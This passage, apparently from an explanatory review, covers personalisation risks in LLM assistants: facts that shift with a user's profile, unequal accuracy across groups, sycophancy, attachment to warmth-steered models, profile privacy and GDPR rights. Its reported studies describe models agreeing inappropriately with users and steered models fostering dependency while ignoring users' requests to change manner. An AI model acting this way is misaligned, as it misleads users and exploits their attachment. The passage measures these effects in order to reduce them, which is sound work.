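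If *p* is 0.3 and γ is 1, the multiplier is −0.2, so the software pushes slightly towards using the history. This helps with questions such as "What did I say I was allergic to?"

The researchers tested the method on 1,000 questions, half about facts and half about the user. The table gives the percentage that Llama 3.1 8B got right with a written profile of the user in the prompt:

| | Questions about the user | Factual questions |
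|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 47.2% | 17.2% |
| Gentle steering only | 48.4% | 20.8% |
| Subtraction only | 37.6% | 80.8% |
| Both, as in step 3 | 46.4% | 75.2% |

Nearly all the improvement came from subtraction, which restores the activations the model would have had without the profile. The method therefore works mostly by turning personalisation off for factual questions, and it depends on the probe. When the researchers replaced the probe with a random one, average accuracy on the two kinds of question fell from 60.8% to 17.2%. The 17.2% isn't a normal accuracy rate, because the benchmark is meant to expose errors caused by personalisation.

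The errors can also affect what people learn. Sun and colleagues had small language models play students who asked larger models for help, and the students' accuracy was 10.5% lower on average when the larger models had a user's history. The remedy recovered 7 points of that loss. Real students might notice more of the mistakes, or they might trust a model that seems to know them.

### TriAlign

Some groups of users may get less accurate answers than others. *TriAlign* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which a model got 62% of objective questions right when it took on the persona of an Obama supporter and 54% when it took on that of a Trump supporter. However, taking on a supporter's persona isn't the same as answering a supporter's question.

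TriAlign trains the model to keep its facts the same for everyone while varying the style. Eight copies of the model answer the same question, each for a person from a different social group. They see feedback on where their answers disagree and try again, for up to four rounds. Each answer earns

reward = correctness + *a* × fit with the group's style − *b* × |correctness − average correctness|,

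where *a* and *b* set the importance of style and consistency. Suppose six of the eight answers are right and *b* is 0.5. The average correctness is 0.75, so a right answer earns 1 − 0.125 = 0.875 before the reward for style, and a wrong one earns −0.375. The training objective also gives extra credit for improving the results of groups that do badly.

TriAlign raised average accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, from 76.7% to 80.5%, and accuracy for the worst-served group from 71.4% to 80.0%. When the prompt spelled out the style each user wanted, the worst-served group improved from 67.1% to 75.7% but remained 7.4 points below the average. A much simpler method, which writes an answer without seeing the profile and then adjusts the style, left a gap of only 1.7 points. However, it matched the style poorly, scoring 0.417 out of 1, compared with 0.697 for TriAlign.

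Nguyen and colleagues trained only one model, with 4 billion parameters, and used language models to write the personas and judge the style. They also compared group averages, which can hide differences. If a model answers questions 1 to 8 of a ten-question test correctly for one group and questions 3 to 10 for another, it scores 80% for both but gives them conflicting answers to four questions.

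### Flattery

A profile can also make a model agree with a user when it should correct her. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 3,298 messages written to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular simulated user. It counted agreement as sycophancy only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt.

A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the message, raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference, so merely having a profile in the prompt doesn't explain the effect. A long conversation about maths and science slightly lowered the rate, while a long personal conversation raised it by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even if it was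 someone else's.

*PersistBench* reports a median failure rate of 97.8% for sycophancy, compared with 53% for misplaced use. Both rates are based on selected questions and count one bad answer in three as a failure, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues' paired comparison is a better guide to how much a profile adds.

Other studies suggest that the effect depends on the model and the kind of context. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links memory profiles to more agreement in most of its tests, but not for Llama 4 Scout, which may have been poor at building the profiles. User context also did not increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1. According to *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), only 5.5% of sycophantic cases were specific to a few profiles, and most of the others occurred with most profiles. This is compatible with the 7-point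 increase, because the model might have agreed with many of these messages even without a profile.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out, or summarising it differently, when a question calls for factual correction. Distance between the profile and the message also helps: with 32,000 tokens of maths and science between them, the profile added only 3.9 points. Repeating a preference before each new message in a long conversation, as suggested earlier, removes that distance. It would be safer to repeat only the relevant preference, such as "likes quiet restaurants", than a paragraph about who the user is.

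### One question, two profiles

A paired test can detect both changed facts and flattery:

1. Write questions with known answers. Include some that touch on a belief in one of the profiles, and make some of those beliefs true, because otherwise a model that always disagrees would pass.
2. Ask each question under two profiles and with no profile, several times each.
3. Have a person or another model list the factual claims in each answer, without the greetings, examples and tone.
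4. Count the questions on which the claims conflict, or on which one user doesn't get a fact that both of them need.
5. Subtract the number of conflicts between repeated answers under the same profile.

The last step matters because a model can contradict itself even when the profile stays the same. If its claims conflict on 11 questions in 100 when the profile changes and on 4 in 100 when it doesn't, the profile probably accounts for about 7. In the wine sauce example, the test should ignore the cooking tip and the warning, and check that neither answer leads the user to think that the alcohol has gone.

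### Attachment to a steered model

An assistant can satisfy a preference for warmth so well that the user becomes attached to it. The strongest evidence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, by a team led by Hannah Rose Kirk, who also proposed the bounds on personalisation described earlier. The team made a vector for relationship-seeking behaviour, which includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of caring about the user. They added it to Llama 3.1 70B at five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) to 1 (very warm).

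In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a strength, a type of topic (personal or political) and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later. The table compares the two positive strengths with the two negative ones in the four-week trial:

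| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

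The warmer models were 11 points more engaging in the first conversation but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of the week increased over time, especially for people with warmer models. The researchers looked for people who liked the model less over time but missed it more, and estimate that warm models led to this pattern in one extra person for every 23 users. They call it a signal of dependency, which is a strong term for a pattern based on a few ratings. Still, people were growing more attached to models that had no measurable benefit for their health.

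Turning the warmth down doesn't always reduce attachment. Attachment peaked at a steering strength of 0.5, and people liked the warmest model less. A company that halved the maximum strength from 1 to 0.5 could therefore increase attachment. Without any steering, the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as Llama steered at 0.28, which isn't far from the peak.

Memory of earlier conversations mostly had no effect, although people clearly noticed it. People whose model had no memory also found the warmer versions more personal. So in this experiment, attachment depended much more on the model's manner than on the information it had about the user.

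The vector also affected accuracy. The model's score on tests of sycophancy rose from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. This vector would therefore make it hard to keep OpenAI's rule that truthfulness shouldn't drift without an explicit instruction, even if the user had asked only for a friendlier tone.

In the same paper, each unit of steering strength raised relationship-seeking by 2.4 points on a 10-point scale, compared with 0.8 for an equivalent step in GPT-4o's prompts and 1.8 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. But the comparison is between different models as well as different methods, and a larger change per step doesn't necessarily mean finer control.

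Steering was also harder for users to override by asking. When simulated users asked for a different manner partway through, prompted models changed by about 4 points, while the steered model changed by less than 0.25 at strengths of −1.5 and 1.5. This is useful in an experiment, where participants shouldn't be able to undo the treatment, but it would be a problem in a product. One of the requests was to act more like a tool, which a user who felt too attached might ask for. This is another reason to give users an off switch.

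Detecting attachment takes weeks, because a test based on first impressions would favour the warm model. Developers should follow users over time and ask how they feel when conversations end, as well as how much they like the assistant. Kirk's team suggests giving less weight to short-term ratings in training, and notes that people came to like the colder models more over the month.

### What a steering strength reveals

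Personalisation requires the assistant to keep information about the user, which it can then mention where it doesn't belong. When *PersistBench* paired health questions with notes about a user's education and formative experiences, models misused the notes in 61% of the questions. An unwanted reference to school may only be awkward in a private chat, but in an email that the assistant drafts to a colleague, it could reveal something the user has never told anyone at work.

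People also tell these systems a lot about themselves. In the relationship-seeking trial, participants rated their comfort with sharing personal thoughts at 68 out of 100 on average, and the warmer models raised that rating by 2.5 points.

A developer can test for exposure by adding an invented secret to a user's profile, such as an appointment at a fertility clinic. She then asks the assistant to write messages to other people and checks them for the secret, including indirect versions such as "I've had a lot of medical appointments lately". PersonaMem-v3, by Jiang and colleagues, tests restraint with sensitive information among other skills. The best remedy is to store less and to withhold sensitive notes from tasks that produce text for anyone other than the user.

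Bo and colleagues argue that steering strengths help with privacy because they contain no personally identifiable data. A strength of −20 for cost is certainly less revealing than the conversation it came from, and it identifies nobody on its own. But an assistant has to link the strength to an account to use it, and the strength then reveals something about a particular person. A low budget setting combined with a family setting at the children's end of the scale suggests a parent who is short of money. If the budget setting drops from 40 to −60 in a week, the user might have lost her job.

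Several settings together can also act as a fingerprint. Five sliders that run from −100 to 100 have 201⁵ combinations, or about 328 billion, around 40 times the world's population. Real settings cluster and change, so they wouldn't identify everyone, but an unusual combination could help match a supposedly anonymous profile to an account. Coarser settings are more private, and most people wouldn't miss the finer ones. With only three positions per slider, there are 243 combinations, so a million users would average more than 4,000 per combination.

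### Seeing, correcting, deleting and moving a profile

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A steering strength linked to an account fits that definition. The law lets people see the data a company holds about them, have errors corrected and, in many cases, have it erased.

Users can inspect and correct a profile most easily when it is written in words, and Pulipaka and colleagues describe such profiles as increasingly common. If the profile stores a steering strength instead, a user needs a label and a sample answer to tell whether it is wrong, and a vector computed from her emails has no label. The dashboards described earlier can show some of what a model assumes about a user, but not everything the company has stored.

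Software that deletes an inferred preference also has to delete the evidence for it. If it removes a budget setting but keeps the conversations the setting came from, the assistant may infer the same setting again. Deletion is much harder if the company has used those conversations to train a model shared by all users.

**Transferring preferences** to another company raises legal and technical problems. The GDPR's right to data portability covers data that a user has provided, if the company processes it automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. EU regulators' guidance also includes data the company observed as she used the service, but excludes what it inferred from that data. Under this guidance, a user could transfer the slider position she chose in SELECT, but perhaps not the one that LEARN guessed from her complaints, though she could still ask to see it.

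A saved steering strength would be little use to another company, because a strength of 20 has different effects on different models. A portable profile should also include a description of the preference and a few choices the user has made, so that the new assistant can calibrate its own setting. These details would reveal more about the user than the number alone, so the user should be able to edit the profile before sending it.

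### Whether a generic assistant is safer

Switching off personalisation removes some of these risks, but a generic assistant also makes mistakes, because it gives everyone the same defaults and can't account for needs it doesn't know about. In Bo and colleagues' study, for example, the unsteered models' suggestions were touristy and adult-oriented.

Personalisation can also make a model more likely to flatter the user. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study of 14 models, adding a user profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement with messages by 7 percentage points on average. Without a profile, the rate ranged from 0.2% to 47.9% across the models, so the choice of model can matter more than whether it has a profile. Training a model for all users can also introduce flattery by accident. The researchers asked Claude Opus to write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness, and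 some of the rules rewarded agreement. A small Llama model trained on rules that emphasised 20 such values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the rules emphasised the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, so the result shows how it can happen but not how often.

*PersistBench* provides the most direct evidence of what users lose when an assistant ignores their history. Pulipaka and colleagues gave the assistant only those notes that were similar enough in meaning to the question. As they raised the similarity threshold from 0% to 60%, the use of notes where they didn't belong fell from 50% to 0%, and sycophancy fell from 88% to 14%. But failures to use a relevant note rose from 20% to 97%, which left the assistant's answers almost generic.

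Whether a strict filter is an improvement depends on which needs it misses. An unwanted remark about quiet restaurants is irritating, but forgetting a shellfish allergy can put someone in hospital. Searching for details similar in meaning to the question is also a poor way to find the allergy, since "Where should I eat dinner?" doesn't mention seafood. Soft preferences can go through a strict filter because little is lost when it drops one by mistake, but allergies and other hard constraints should bypass it.
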